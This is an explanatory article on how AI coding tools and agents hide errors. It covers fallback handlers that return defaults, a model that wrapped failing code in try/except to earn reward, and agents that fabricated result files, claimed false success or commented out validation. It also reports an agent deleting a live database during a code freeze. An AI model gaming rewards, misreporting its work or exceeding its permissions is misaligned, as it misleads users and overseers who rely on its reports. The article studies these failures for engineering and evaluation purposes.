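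Goedecke finds hidden fallbacks worse in prototypes than in production code. A developer changing an existing application can remove them before submitting the changes. Someone trying out an idea usually looks at the results instead of reading each line, so a hidden fallback can lead to a wrong conclusion about the idea. These are one programmer's impressions, and he gives no count of how often this happens.

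In a study published in January 2026, Columbia DAPLab, a university research group, built more than 15 applications with five coding tools and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. The group listed one of these patterns, poor error handling, among its main findings. In one journal app, a button was supposed to summarise the user's entry with a language model. The agent had used a placeholder instead of asking for a real access key, so the call failed and the app displayed a stock sentence beginning "Today was a good day". In another example, the app caught the error but recorded it only in the browser's developer console, while the user saw a "Generating…" message that never went away. The group reported no rates, so its study shows that the pattern occurs across applications but not how common it is.

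In a more direct test, described in IEEE Spectrum in January 2026, Jamie Twiss asked several versions of ChatGPT to fix code that used a column missing from its data table. No change to the code can supply the missing column, so the helpful response is to point out the problem. Older versions tended to do that or add a check for the column, while newer ones were more likely to return code that ran without errors but gave a wrong result. The test was small and used a single task, so it is weak evidence for a general decline.

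### Does training reward hidden errors?

Goedecke's "best guess" is that the habit comes from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts a task many times and receives a numerical reward for good attempts. Code with a fallback is more likely to run, so training might make fallbacks more frequent. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on what the reward measures.

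According to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), rewards for writing code commonly depend on running it and checking that it behaves correctly. If the tests compare results with known answers, returning zero earns nothing. The incentive appears when the tests are loose or when the reward gives credit for running at all. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a reward of that kind, designed to give a model some guidance on tasks where most attempts fail. Valid syntax earns 0.2, running without an error earns 0.4, and printing any output earns 0.6. A program that passes *k* of its *T* tests earns

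*R* = 0.6 + 0.4 × *k* / *T*

Under this rule, a program that crashes scores 0.2. If a handler catches the exception and prints a zero, the score rises to 0.6, although the program still passes no tests.

*Kevin* (2025) documents a model that responded to such an incentive. The researchers were training it to write fast code for graphics processors, and they compared the results with those of PyTorch, a standard library. In one case, the model put its own incorrect code inside a `try` block and called PyTorch's version in the `except` block, so the final answer was correct even though its own code had failed. The researchers then gave zero reward to any program that contained `try` or `except`. This rule works for short numerical routines, but most software needs some exception handlers.

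*Maco-RL* (2026) is evidence against treating error suppression as the main way that models exploit a reward. In its software-engineering tasks, the main exploits involved copying rather than suppressing errors. The model retrieved the official fix from the project's version history, or found another copy of the function it was supposed to write. But the researchers were describing ways to get the reward without doing the work, so they might not have noticed an unnecessary fallback in otherwise correct code.

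Another possible explanation is that models learn from code that people wrote. *CatchAll* (Tao, Gu et al., 2026) cites several studies in which developers' own exception handling was often incomplete, untested or missing. Reinforcement learning can also produce a hidden fallback, as it did in *Kevin*, but how much it contributes to the everyday habits of coding assistants is unknown. A good way to find out would be to count these handlers in one model's code before and after reinforcement learning.

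### Patches that pass their tests and remain insecure

A patch can pass its tests and still fail at its purpose, even if it doesn't catch any exceptions. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) studies this in security repairs. It uses "silent failure" more narrowly than usual, to mean a patch that passes its functional checks but leaves a vulnerability in place or adds a new one.

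They gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old by 2026. Twenty of the 1,050 runs produced no valid output, which left 1,030. A patch became a candidate if it met two conditions:

- It contained no syntax errors and passed the available functional checks, including any tests for the task.
- It then failed a security check, either because the scanner Bandit reported a serious problem or because a risk score reached 15. The score rose when, for example, input from a user and a dangerous operation appeared in the same patch.

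This produced 252 candidates. One researcher reviewed them all by hand and rejected 82 as false alarms. Of the 170 confirmed cases, 131 clearly contained the vulnerability and 39 had a partial defence that an attacker could plausibly get around. A second researcher independently judged a sample of 35 candidates, and the two agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

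Bai and colleagues sorted the cases into three types. In 82 cases the agent omitted a necessary protection, often by keeping a dangerous function call from the original code. In 52 cases it introduced a new weakness, such as a password or signing key written directly into the program. In the other 36 its attempted defence was inadequate. The inadequate defences had the highest average risk score, and they may also mislead a reviewer who sees a check and assumes it works.

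In one task, an agent had to repair code that built a system command from outside input. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but it kept the call that executed the command, so an attacker could still have inserted their own command. The patch passed because the tests used only harmless inputs. More tests of the same kind would not have exposed the flaw.

Four of the frameworks divide the work among several model roles. Most of their confirmed cases included a reviewer, but it rarely raised the security problem. In one case, the planning role split a file-reading task into steps but left out the requirement that users have access to only one folder. The programming role followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the code after checking that it did what the plan described.

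The programmer and reviewer were also the same model, which may explain part of the problem. On 26 of the tasks, at least three frameworks left the same type of weakness, and these shared weaknesses accounted for 107 of the 170 cases. But the frameworks shared tasks and much of their prompts as well as a model, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

The 170 cases are about one in six of the runs, but this is not an estimate of how often such patches occur, because after the first round the researchers chose tasks partly to find more examples of particular patterns. Their checks could also miss vulnerabilities, and a stronger model might do better.

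### Writing better exception handlers

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent not to hide errors. Some programmers give their agents standing instructions to pass errors up to the calling code and never to invent default values. Others ask the agent to reread its changes and replace any placeholder with an exception. Goedecke mentions reports that repeating "DO NOT WRITE FALLBACK CODE" several times helps, but these reports are anecdotal.

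Tao and colleagues give the model more information about the project. Their system, CatchAll, writes Java `catch` blocks for Android apps. It traces the function calls around a piece of code, because an exception often starts several files away. It looks up which exceptions those calls tend to raise, using a collection of handlers from 3,200 open-source projects, and the model picks the most likely type. CatchAll then retrieves 20 similar handlers from other projects and has the model turn them into a general pattern and fill it in for the code at hand.

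The researchers tested 100 handlers from four apps with unit tests that trigger the exceptions. With GPT-4o, 29% of CatchAll's handlers passed, compared with 25% for the best existing method and 13% when the model was given only the code snippet. CatchAll's lead of four handlers over the best existing method could be due to chance. On a larger set of 1,000 handlers, the researchers compared what each one was meant to do, such as log the error, retry or re-raise it, with what the developers had chosen. CatchAll scored 60.1% and the best alternative 48.0%, a much more convincing difference. Removing the information about which calls raise which exceptions cut the pass rate from 29% to 9%, so that information seems to matter most.

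Even so, about 70% of the generated handlers failed their tests. The benchmark treats the developers' handlers as the right answers and contains only places where a developer had already decided to catch an exception, so it doesn't test whether CatchAll would recognise an exception that ought to reach the operator. One of the compared methods re-raised every exception it caught and passed 9% of the tests, but in the invoice program re-raising would have been better than returning zero.

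CatchAll can also cause the fallback problem. The example pattern in its prompt logs the exception and then assigns a default value. The log records the exception, but the rest of the program receives the default as though it were a real result.

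## Letting a model stand in for code that cannot run

Healing code and patches leave something for a developer to read, but a model that stands in for code leaves only its result.

### How Chain of Code works

Some questions need both calculation and judgement. To count the sarcastic remarks in an essay, for example, a program has to add correctly and recognise sarcasm, and recognising sarcasm is almost impossible in ordinary Python. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024; first released in December 2023) divides such questions between Python and a language model.

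In Chain of Code, the model first writes a short program to answer the question, and the program may call functions that don't exist. Python then tries to run each line. If the line works, Python updates the program state. If it raises any exception, the model receives the question, the earlier lines and the history of the program state, and predicts the state after the failed line. Python then continues from the predicted state to the next line. The final answer is the value of the variable `answer` at the end of the program.

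One of the paper's examples has three lines:

| Line | What happens | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `answer = 0` | Python runs it | `answer` is 0 |
| `answer += is_sarcastic("you don't say")` | Python fails because `is_sarcastic` does not exist, and the model predicts the new state | `answer` is 1 |
| `answer += 1` | Python runs it | `answer` is 2 |

On the second line, the model both judges that the remark is sarcastic, which counts as 1, and adds this 1 to `answer`. Python would never get the addition wrong, but the model receives the whole line. Another of the paper's programs, which counts the fruit in a list, avoids this by putting the judgement on its own line, `object_is_fruit = is_fruit(object)`. The model supplies only true or false, and Python does the counting.

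The program state passes to the model and back as text. This works for numbers, lists and other built-in types, but the model cannot change an object of a class the program defines, such as an `Invoice`.

### The results, and later tests of the idea

Li and colleagues tested Chain of Code on BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks chosen because language models found them difficult. With text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, Chain of Code answered 84% of the questions correctly. The same model scored 72% when it reasoned step by step in words and 55% when it answered directly. The average human rater scored 68%.

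Neither half of the method did well alone. Python scored 48% when programs it could not run counted as failures. The model scored 57% when it emulated the whole program, or 63% when it also wrote down the state after each step. A simpler version, which ran the whole program in Python and had the model emulate all of it if that failed, reached 80% to 82%. The prompts contained three solved examples of the same task. When the examples came from other tasks instead, Chain of Code fell to 61%, against 55% for reasoning in words.

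These scores are now out of date, but later work supports leaving the calculation to Python. In *Learning to Reason via Program Generation, Emulation, and Search*, Weir, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to write programs with undefined functions and then emulate running them, without using Python. After a search for the best program for each task, the larger model averaged 66.1% on nine tasks, compared with 59.5% for a similar model trained on ordinary instructions. However, when the task was adding large numbers, it got only 64% of the sums right.

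In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how much running the code contributes. Six models attempted problems from 40 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and arithmetic, in three ways. They answered correctly 17.21% of the time when they reasoned in words, and barely more often, 17.37%, when they wrote a Python program and emulated it themselves. When Python ran the program, the figure rose to 48.84%.

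These results also show roughly how much emulation helps as a fallback. Python didn't produce the right answer in about 51% of the runs. Emulation was right where Python was not in 1.61% of all runs, so it would have corrected about 3% of the failures. The six models were small or old, and the failures include programs that ran normally but gave wrong answers, so a stronger model might correct more. But the tasks required no judgement, which leaves a model little to add.

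### A judgement or a bug

Chain of Code hands over a line after any exception. This is reasonable for a throwaway program that answers one question. In software that runs every day, it treats two very different situations alike:

```python
from rates import to_euros

reminder = is_reminder(note)
amount = to_euros(1250, "USD")
```

The third line checks whether a supplier's covering note is a reminder about an unpaid bill. Suppliers have so many polite ways to phrase one that nobody has tried to write `is_reminder`. The program is designed to raise the exception and use the model's answer, so the operator has nothing to fix.

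The last line is ordinary code from a library. Suppose someone has set up a new server and forgotten to install `rates`. The import fails, and the model, which has nothing to calculate, leaves the state as it is. `to_euros` is then undefined, so the model has to predict the amount. It might give 1,150 euros, based on exchange rates in its training data. The figure looks fine and the operator has no sign that the library is missing, but the rate could be a year out of date, and the next invoice may get a different one.

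The problem is worse if the failed line was supposed to do something outside the program. If `receipt = send_payment(invoice)` fails because the bank's server is down, the model can predict a receipt number even though no money has moved.

Catching only named exceptions would separate most of these cases. Python raises a `NameError` for an undefined name. If the handler caught only this exception, the program would stop at the import with a message that names the missing library. Bad input and a failed connection to the bank would reach the operator too, because they raise other exceptions. But a misspelled variable also raises a `NameError`, so the model would still cover up typing mistakes. An exception made for the purpose avoids this:

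```python
class NeedsJudgement(Exception):
    pass

def is_reminder(note):
    raise NeedsJudgement

try:
    reminder = is_reminder(note)
except NeedsJudgement:
    reminder = ask_model("Is this a payment reminder?", note)
```

Now the model receives only the cases that a developer has marked for it. The developer could also have `is_reminder` call the model directly, with no exception or fallback. Chain of Code cannot do this so easily, because a model writes a new program for each question. It could still require the model to list the functions it intends to leave undefined, and stop on any exception not caused by calling one of them.

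### Guessing values to explore incomplete code

Guessed values do less harm if nobody mistakes the results for real ones. *LExecutor* (Souza and Pradel, 2023) guesses missing values so that developers can run incomplete code, such as a function cut out of a large project. Developers can then look for crashes, or compare a function's behaviour before and after a change, without installing everything the project needs.

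LExecutor intercepts every use of a variable, attribute or function. If the value exists, the program uses it. If Python raises a `NameError` or an `AttributeError`, a small neural model uses the surrounding code to predict which of 23 kinds of value is needed. LExecutor inserts a standard example of that kind, such as 1 for a positive whole number or "a" for text. It does not catch other exceptions, so an ordinary logical error can still stop the program.

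The model's first choice matched the kind of value seen in real runs about 80% of the time. Souza and Pradel tried LExecutor on 1,000 functions from five open-source projects, without any of the surrounding code. LExecutor raised the share of lines that ran from 4.1% to 51.6%. Like the proceed rate, this figure measures how far the code got, not whether its results were right. If an invoice amount were missing, LExecutor would set it to 1, which is enough to test whether the following lines run but can't be used to pay the invoice.

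Newer tools give this job to large language models. *Treefix* (Souza, 2025) has a model write the missing definitions as code and improve them after each attempt. This got 84% of the lines to run in one set of code fragments and 82% in another. *SelfPiCo* (2024) uses error messages to fill in missing code, and has helped find 51 type errors.

### How accurately models emulate code

In 2024, models could follow short, simple programs but not much more. *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues, 2024) tested six models, including GPT-4, on programs of increasing length and complexity. GPT-4 coped well with simple instructions in sequence, but accuracy fell sharply when loops were nested more than two levels deep.

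Some correct answers did not come from following the code. Given a long list and a sorting program, GPT-3.5 stopped working through the steps and wrote out the sorted list. If the program had a bug, this shortcut would give the result the programmer wanted instead of the one the code produces. The answer is therefore no evidence that the code works, even though the shortcut may seem useful in a fallback.

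Errors build up over a long program as they do over a series of repairs. La Malfa and colleagues put the chance of getting all *k* independent parts right at (1 − δ)^*k*, where δ is the chance of an error in each part. With an error rate of 1%, a model would get all 100 parts of a program right only 37% of the time. The steps of a loop often depend on one another, so a single mistake can make every later step wrong. In an example from *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash calculated 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 instead of 8 and used the wrong number in later terms.

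One study tested four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, on 427 short Python programs. Their accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model, the source of the programs and the kind of input. The published counts add up to failure rates of 5.9% on ordinary inputs, 10.8% on edge cases, such as empty or very long lists, and 8.5% on invalid inputs, where the models should have recognised that the program would raise an error. A fallback receives the inputs that the normal code could not handle, so the rates for edge cases and invalid inputs are probably the better guide to how often it would fail.

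*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) has the most recent results. It tested models that could not run any code on 400 cases made from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly from programming contests. Each case has four questions. In the first two, the model predicts the program's output, first for an input that needs a short run and then for one that needs a longer run. In one case, the loop repeats 5 times in the short run and 1,002 times in the long one. In the other two, the model predicts the values of certain variables during the longer run, once inside a loop and once just after it.

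| Model and reasoning setting | Output, short run | Output, long run | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |

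The best model is far ahead of those from 2024 but still gets almost a quarter of the longer runs wrong. Its accuracy also depends heavily on reasoning, and Chen and colleagues allowed up to an hour of it per answer. A service with a customer waiting may have to use a faster setting.

Across all settings, moving from the short to the long input of the same Python program made 528 right answers wrong and 147 wrong answers right. The longer inputs also changed the values and sometimes the path through the code, so length may not be the only cause.

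Chain of Code gives the model an easier task, which is to predict the state after a single line from the state before it. But a single line can call a function that runs for thousands of steps. The benchmark includes one such function from NetworkX, a widely used Python library for analysing networks. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of the 120 questions about it, and the other settings answered none. One function cannot represent all library code, but code like it is common in production.

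Models may also tend to judge faulty code as sound. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) tested whether models could tell if programs had particular faults, such as never finishing. On programs of 101 to 400 lines, most models largely stopped detecting the faults, although they still recognised sound programs. A model with this tendency, used as a fallback, would return a normal-looking result where the real code would have raised an exception.

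Training can improve emulation. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trained models on step-by-step descriptions of real runs, and the models then used emulation to check their own solutions to contest problems. It is harder to know how well any model would emulate part of a large application, because most benchmarks test single functions or short pieces of code, as *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026) points out.

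### Everyday stand-ins

Few programs emulate Python line by line, but many use a model to get past data that their own code cannot handle.

One common case is code that fails on a reply from another model. Programs often ask for replies in JSON, a text format with named fields, and check them against a schema, which lists the accepted fields, types and formats. A reply may fail because the model put formatting marks around the JSON or left out a bracket. *Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers* (2026) describes a system that removes such marks with ordinary code and uses the model again only for fields whose values break a rule. In one reply, the model wrote widths of 3.8 and 13.0 as 0.38 and 1.3, probably because it confused two units of length. Both versions are valid numbers, so only a rule about plausible widths could catch the mistake.

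When the model tries again, its prompt includes the rule it broke. This helps it produce a value that follows the rule, but the value may still be wrong. If the rule is that the payment due date must be after the invoice date, the model can satisfy it by changing either date.

Cleaning up a reply's format can also reveal a second error, such as text that is too long for its field. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) therefore reports both errors. A program that treated every removed formatting mark as a successful repair would wrongly count these replies as fixed.

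A model can also read a record that a parser has rejected, as `ask_model` does with the invoice date. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on a similar task, extracting data from articles, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, all supplied as text. GPT-5.4, which came first overall, followed the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were right, and it got every value right in 46.9% of the records.

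The scoring was strict. "United States" counted as wrong if the expected answer was "American", as did a list in the wrong order. The team also turned reasoning off where possible. It works for a company whose own model is in the ranking. Even so, a program that needs ten correct fields from each invoice is likely to get some errors.

The third everyday form involves no error message at all. This program decides what to do with an invoice:

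```python
if order_number in open_orders:
    decision = "approve"
elif amount > 10000:
    decision = "ask a manager"
else:
    decision = ask_model(invoice)
```

An invoice for 3,000 euros with no order number goes to the model because nobody wrote a rule for it. Another invoice for the same amount goes to the model because its order number is "po-1182", the list of open orders contains "PO-1182", and Python treats capital and lowercase letters as different. The model may sensibly approve both, and the faulty comparison then stays in the program.

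This again confuses a judgement with a bug, but without an exception to catch. The developer can instead specify the cases meant for the model, here with `elif order_number is None`, and have the final `else` raise an exception. The second invoice would then reach a person, who could correct the comparison.

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models on decisions of this general kind by having them turn customers' orders into instructions for software. The strongest model, GPT-OSS 120B, always followed the schema, but only 81% to 83% of its decisions were right. Gemma-2-2B, a very small model, also followed the schema every time when the system enforced it, but only 2% of its decisions were right, and in 41.7% of cases it made what the paper calls an "unsafe acceptance".

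### What a schema check can establish

A schema check can find errors in a reply's form, such as a missing field, a word in place of a number, or a date with a thirteenth month. It cannot verify that the values are true, because the schema contains no information about the particular invoice.

Suppose the model reads the line "Date: 03/04/2026" on the invoice from Milan and returns this:

```json
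{"issued": "2026-03-04"}
```

The reply passes because the field is present, the date is in year-month-day format, and 4 March 2026 is a real day. But the supplier meant 3 April, so the program will pay a month too early. A rule against future dates would not catch the error, because both dates have passed by the time the invoice arrives.

Even strong models often give wrong answers in the right format. In the test by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning gave 404 wrong answers out of 1,600. At most 18 of them broke the required format, so checking only the format would have missed at least 386.

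Several companies now offer a mode that guarantees that a model's output follows a given schema. *ExtractBench* (2026) explains that the provider turns the schema into a grammar and, at each step, lets the model choose only text that the grammar allows. This prevents many parsing errors, but a schema check then passes whether or not the model could read the document. The extracted values can still be wrong. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), human reviewers changed 272 of the 858 values in 100 model extractions, all of which followed their schemas by design.

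*ExtractBench* found that enforcing a strict schema could even lower accuracy when the schema was complex. Without enforcement, a model that has trouble with part of a document can leave a field out or return an empty value, but if a strict schema requires a date, the model has to give one. It is better to allow an empty value for `issued` and send invoices without a date to a person.

To check whether a date is correct, the program needs a second source. If the same invoice gives a delivery date of 28/03/2026, the supplier must write the day first, since there is no month 28. The invoice date is then 3 April, and a few lines of ordinary code can reject the model's answer. If neither this invoice nor the supplier's earlier ones show whether the day or the month comes first, asking the model again will not settle it, and somebody has to ask the supplier.

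## What an agent does when one of its tools fails

Suppose an agent has to record a supplier's invoice and schedule the payment. The model writes a request to call a tool, `fetch_invoice`, and the surrounding software, called the harness, runs the tool. If the supplier's server refuses access, the harness passes the error to the model as text, such as "HTTP Error 403: Forbidden". The model can then call the tool again, change the request, try another tool or tell the user about the problem. It can also write an invoice record without having seen the invoice.

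With healing code or `ask_model`, ordinary code catches the exception before calling a model, so it can alert the operator whatever the model answers. An agent's harness can also alert the operator, but the person who set the task may read only the agent's final message. The model that chose how to handle the error also writes that message, and if it leaves the error out, the user has no reason to look for one.

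### Retry, correct or stop

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, sort tool errors into four kinds, each of which calls for a different response:

| Kind of error | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | The server is temporarily unavailable | Repeat the same call, if that is safe |
| Fixable | A required value is empty | Call again with the value corrected |
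| Unrecoverable | The service requires a token the agent does not have | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | A file is missing | Depends on the context |

An agent that repeats a call can pay a supplier twice, just as rerunning a crashed script can. This can happen, for example, when the first call times out but the payment still goes through. The team's controlled experiments used only tools that read data, so they did not measure this risk.

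The researchers kept the error text the same and changed how it reached the model. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of messages, each labelled as coming from the user, the model or a tool. An error normally arrives in a tool message. The team compared this with four alternatives:

- **Guidance in the tool message.** One sentence after the error tells the model what to do, for example that the failure is temporary and the same call should succeed.
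- **Replacement.** The failed call and its error disappear from the conversation. A note describing them, with the same guidance, goes at the end of the user's request.
- **New message, history kept.** The failed call and its error stay where they are, and the note follows as a new user message.
- **New message, history removed.** The note arrives as a new user message, but the failed call and its error are gone.

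### The same error in a different place

The first experiment used 60 invented scenarios in which a model looks up something such as a flight or a parcel. Six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters each went through 720 conversations. When the error stayed in the tool message and the model got no guidance, five of the six repeated the call after at most 37% of transient errors, and Qwen3-8B never did. When a note beside the user's request replaced the failed exchange, still without guidance, all six repeated the call at least 95% of the time.

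The note alone also made two models retry after unrecoverable errors, when they should have stopped. The share of cases in which they stopped fell from 100% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 60% for Qwen3-8B. Adding the sentence of guidance brought both back to 100%.

Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem and almost never stopped calling tools. With the replacement note, even the instruction "Do not call any tool again." had no effect in 60 attempts. A new user message after the failed exchange made it stop in 59 of 60.

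In a second experiment, Woo and colleagues tested 13 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on new scenarios. Keeping the history and adding a message led to the right next action more often than replacement did, by 3.9 percentage points for the smaller models and 5.3 for the larger ones. Excluding two Llama models, the difference was close to zero. With replacement, Llama-3.3-70B stopped after only 2% of unrecoverable errors, compared with 95% when the errors arrived in the normal way and 100% when a new message followed the original history.

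The team also inserted errors at 30 points in six real coding sessions and tested two models, one from each size group. The models chose the right action in 21% to 23% of cases when the error was in its usual place, and in 56% to 58% when the researchers kept the history and added a new message. The advantage of adding a message over replacement was statistically significant only for Qwen3.6-27B, and it lost significance when the researchers stopped counting responses that mixed the right call with other calls.

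The guidance contains the answer, so these scores measure how well a model follows advice. Something else has to work out the advice. Woo and colleagues built that step into an inference engine, the software that runs a model, using rules that classify each error by its wording. On ToolMaze, a benchmark they had not examined when they wrote the rules, the engine gave the right guidance for 29.8% of explicit errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9% and none for the rest.

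Even so, the pass rate on tasks with a failing tool rose by 14.2 points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones. A version that was given the type of each error scored another 17 to 19 points higher, so better classification would probably help a lot. When a failure is permanent, ToolMaze counts the task as passed if the model stops, even though the task remains undone. The engine's guidance made no measurable difference on another benchmark, Loud/Quiet, which has 24 longer tasks.

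### What the agents did without access

For a more realistic test, the team gave a coding agent, Qwen Code, six small programming tasks. In each, the agent had to fetch data from a service, write a result file and run tests on it. In one version of the tasks, the service refused every request and replied that a token was required. The agent never received any data, so it must have fabricated the contents of any result file it wrote.

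| Model | How the error arrived | Runs that reported the problem | Runs that wrote a result file | Mean requests to the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | In the tool message | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | In the tool message | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Also in a new message, with guidance | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Also in a new message, with guidance | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 |

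The same agent also fabricated files on two other widely used engines, llama.cpp and vLLM, in 17% to 33% of runs.

The table counts a run as reporting the problem if its final message contained certain keywords, which overstates how often the agents that received no guidance reported it. When the researchers read the seven reports from those agents, one said that the tests had passed after the agent added an authorization header, and another only listed possible causes. Two more described the error correctly, but the agents had left a fabricated result file behind. The agent reported the refusal and left no invented data in only three of the 12 runs. An honest message is of limited use if the fabricated file remains, because a program that later reads the file will not have the message.

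With the new message, the agents reported the refusal in all 12 runs. But the runs were not independent, because they used two models from the same family on the same six tasks. Even if they had been, 12 successes out of 12 would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 20%. Repeating the runs would not help, since the engine gives the same output each time, so further tests need more tasks and other agents.

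The guidance for this kind of error also instructed the model to tell the user what had happened. The experiment therefore shows that two fairly small open models followed a clear instruction, but not that they would have recognised a hopeless error by themselves or that the strongest commercial models need such guidance.

When the service failed only twice and then recovered, Qwen3-32B passed the tests in all six runs with the new message, up from three without it, but Qwen3-8B passed in two, down from three.

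How often agents fabricate may also depend on what the task requires. In the lookup scenarios, the team searched 3,261 text answers to unrecoverable errors and found only two invented values, both meter readings. A user who asks about a meter can accept "I couldn't get the reading" as an answer. Such an answer is less acceptable when a coding task requires a result file, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to show that this caused the difference in fabrication.

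### Claiming success after a failure

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies how often agents claim to have finished a task when the state of the system shows they have not, which it calls false success. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund is on its way when the database contains no refund.

Advani's main data come from tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and telecom companies. Another program plays the customer, and the benchmark checks whether the database ends up in the right state. He collected 9,876 runs by eight models or model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 1,730 of the runs failed.

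He sorted the failures by searching each closing message for set phrases. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" marked a false success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human marked an honest failure. He classed messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, as ambiguous. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. On a sample of 200 false successes and honest failures, human labels matched the phrase search 91.5% of the time (Cohen's kappa of 0.86).

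The 616 false successes are 36% of the failures but only 6% of all runs. If every run that succeeded also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of the claims were false.

These figures also include errors other than failed tools, such as misunderstanding the request or changing the wrong booking, and Advani did not separate these cases. His phrase search also does not check whether each claim is true. If an agent cancelled the wrong flight and then wrote that "the flight has been cancelled", the search would count a false success even though the agent did cancel a flight.

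False successes made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks and about 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom. This is probably because the simulated customer in telecom tasks can check the system independently. If an agent claims to have fixed a phone, the customer may immediately reply that it still doesn't work, whereas an airline customer has to take the agent's word that it issued a refund. Advani presents this explanation as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only domain in the benchmark where the customer can check, and it has just 15 false successes.

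The search phrases could also explain some of the gap. Many of them concern refunds, orders and bookings, so the search might miss a claim that mobile data is working again. But even if all the ambiguous telecom cases were false successes, the share would rise only to about 21%. The phrases could explain the rest of the gap only if the search misclassified many false claims as honest failures.

The share also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason before it answers. In the runs Advani inspected, the Qwen model generated reasoning about why an action should have worked but didn't check whether it had. Because these are shares of each model's failures, a model that seldom fails could have a high share and still make few false claims.

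Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to use apps for email, payments and shopping. An agent ends each task by recording "success" or "fail" in a database, so he could check its claim without searching for phrases. Two of the four agent designs never recorded a failure, so he left them out. The other two recorded success in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs, or 76%. About 71% of the successes they recorded were false. The models were old, with GPT-4o among the strongest, so newer agents would presumably fail less often. But even with a more capable model, an operator can't use the status field to detect failures if the agent never records them.

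### Can another model spot a false claim?

Many developers use a second language model to judge an agent's work. Advani gave five judges about 95 false successes and 105 real successes from tau2-bench and asked whether the agent had completed each task. He scored the judges by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge.

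Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best result as a judge, scoring 0.640 when the agent's closing message was missing and 0.576 when it was included. Asking for a step-by-step review or supplying a checklist helped little. Even when given the full task specification, with the list of expected actions, Sonnet scored only 0.632.

Advani's explanation is that the judges took confident language as evidence. They were more likely to mark an honest failure as a failure than to mark a false success as one. An operator who used such a judge to compare agents could end up preferring the one that hides its failures. However, the judges could read only the conversation, not the database. A newer model might do better, and one with access to the database would have a much easier task.

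A simple statistical classifier, trained on the wording of earlier runs, scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. It scored at most 0.71 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. He also reports that people who reviewed the 10% of runs ranked most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes using the classifier's ranking and 13% using the best judge's.

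This comparison is unfair to the judge. Nearly half of its test cases were false successes, so even a perfect judge could have found only about 21% of them by flagging one case in ten. Only about 7% of the classifier's test cases were false successes, so flagging one in ten could have caught all of them. AUROC does not depend on this proportion, and the classifier still scored clearly higher on it.

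### Failures that users caught

Benchmarks can check an agent's claim against a known correct final state. People who use coding agents at work have to notice false claims themselves, and some report them on GitHub. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 GitHub reports from the projects of 13 coding tools and models. They used three language models to narrow these to 789 candidates, then confirmed 547 safety failures by hand.

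Four of their categories involve an agent hiding or misreporting a failure:

| Category | What the agent did | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Claimed an action or investigation without evidence that it took place | 86 |
| Fabrication | Produced false evidence, such as an invented test log | 53 |
| False assurance | Presented a flawed or untested solution with great confidence | 50 |
| Evasive repair | Concealed an error or failing test instead of fixing the cause | 13 |

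One incident can belong to several categories, so the numbers cannot be added together. The category names describe what the agents produced, and the researchers make no claim about the agents' intent.

In one case, an agent caused a crash and then fabricated a history of code changes that shifted the blame away from its own changes. In another case, an agent met a type error and commented out the validation code that raised it. This evasive repair hides a failure in the same way as the unnecessary fallbacks that coding assistants write.

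Al Hasan and Biswas also cite the Replit incident of July 2025, in which a coding agent ran unauthorised commands and deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. A false statement about a repair is easier to miss than a deleted database, and one of the 547 reports describes such a statement in detail.

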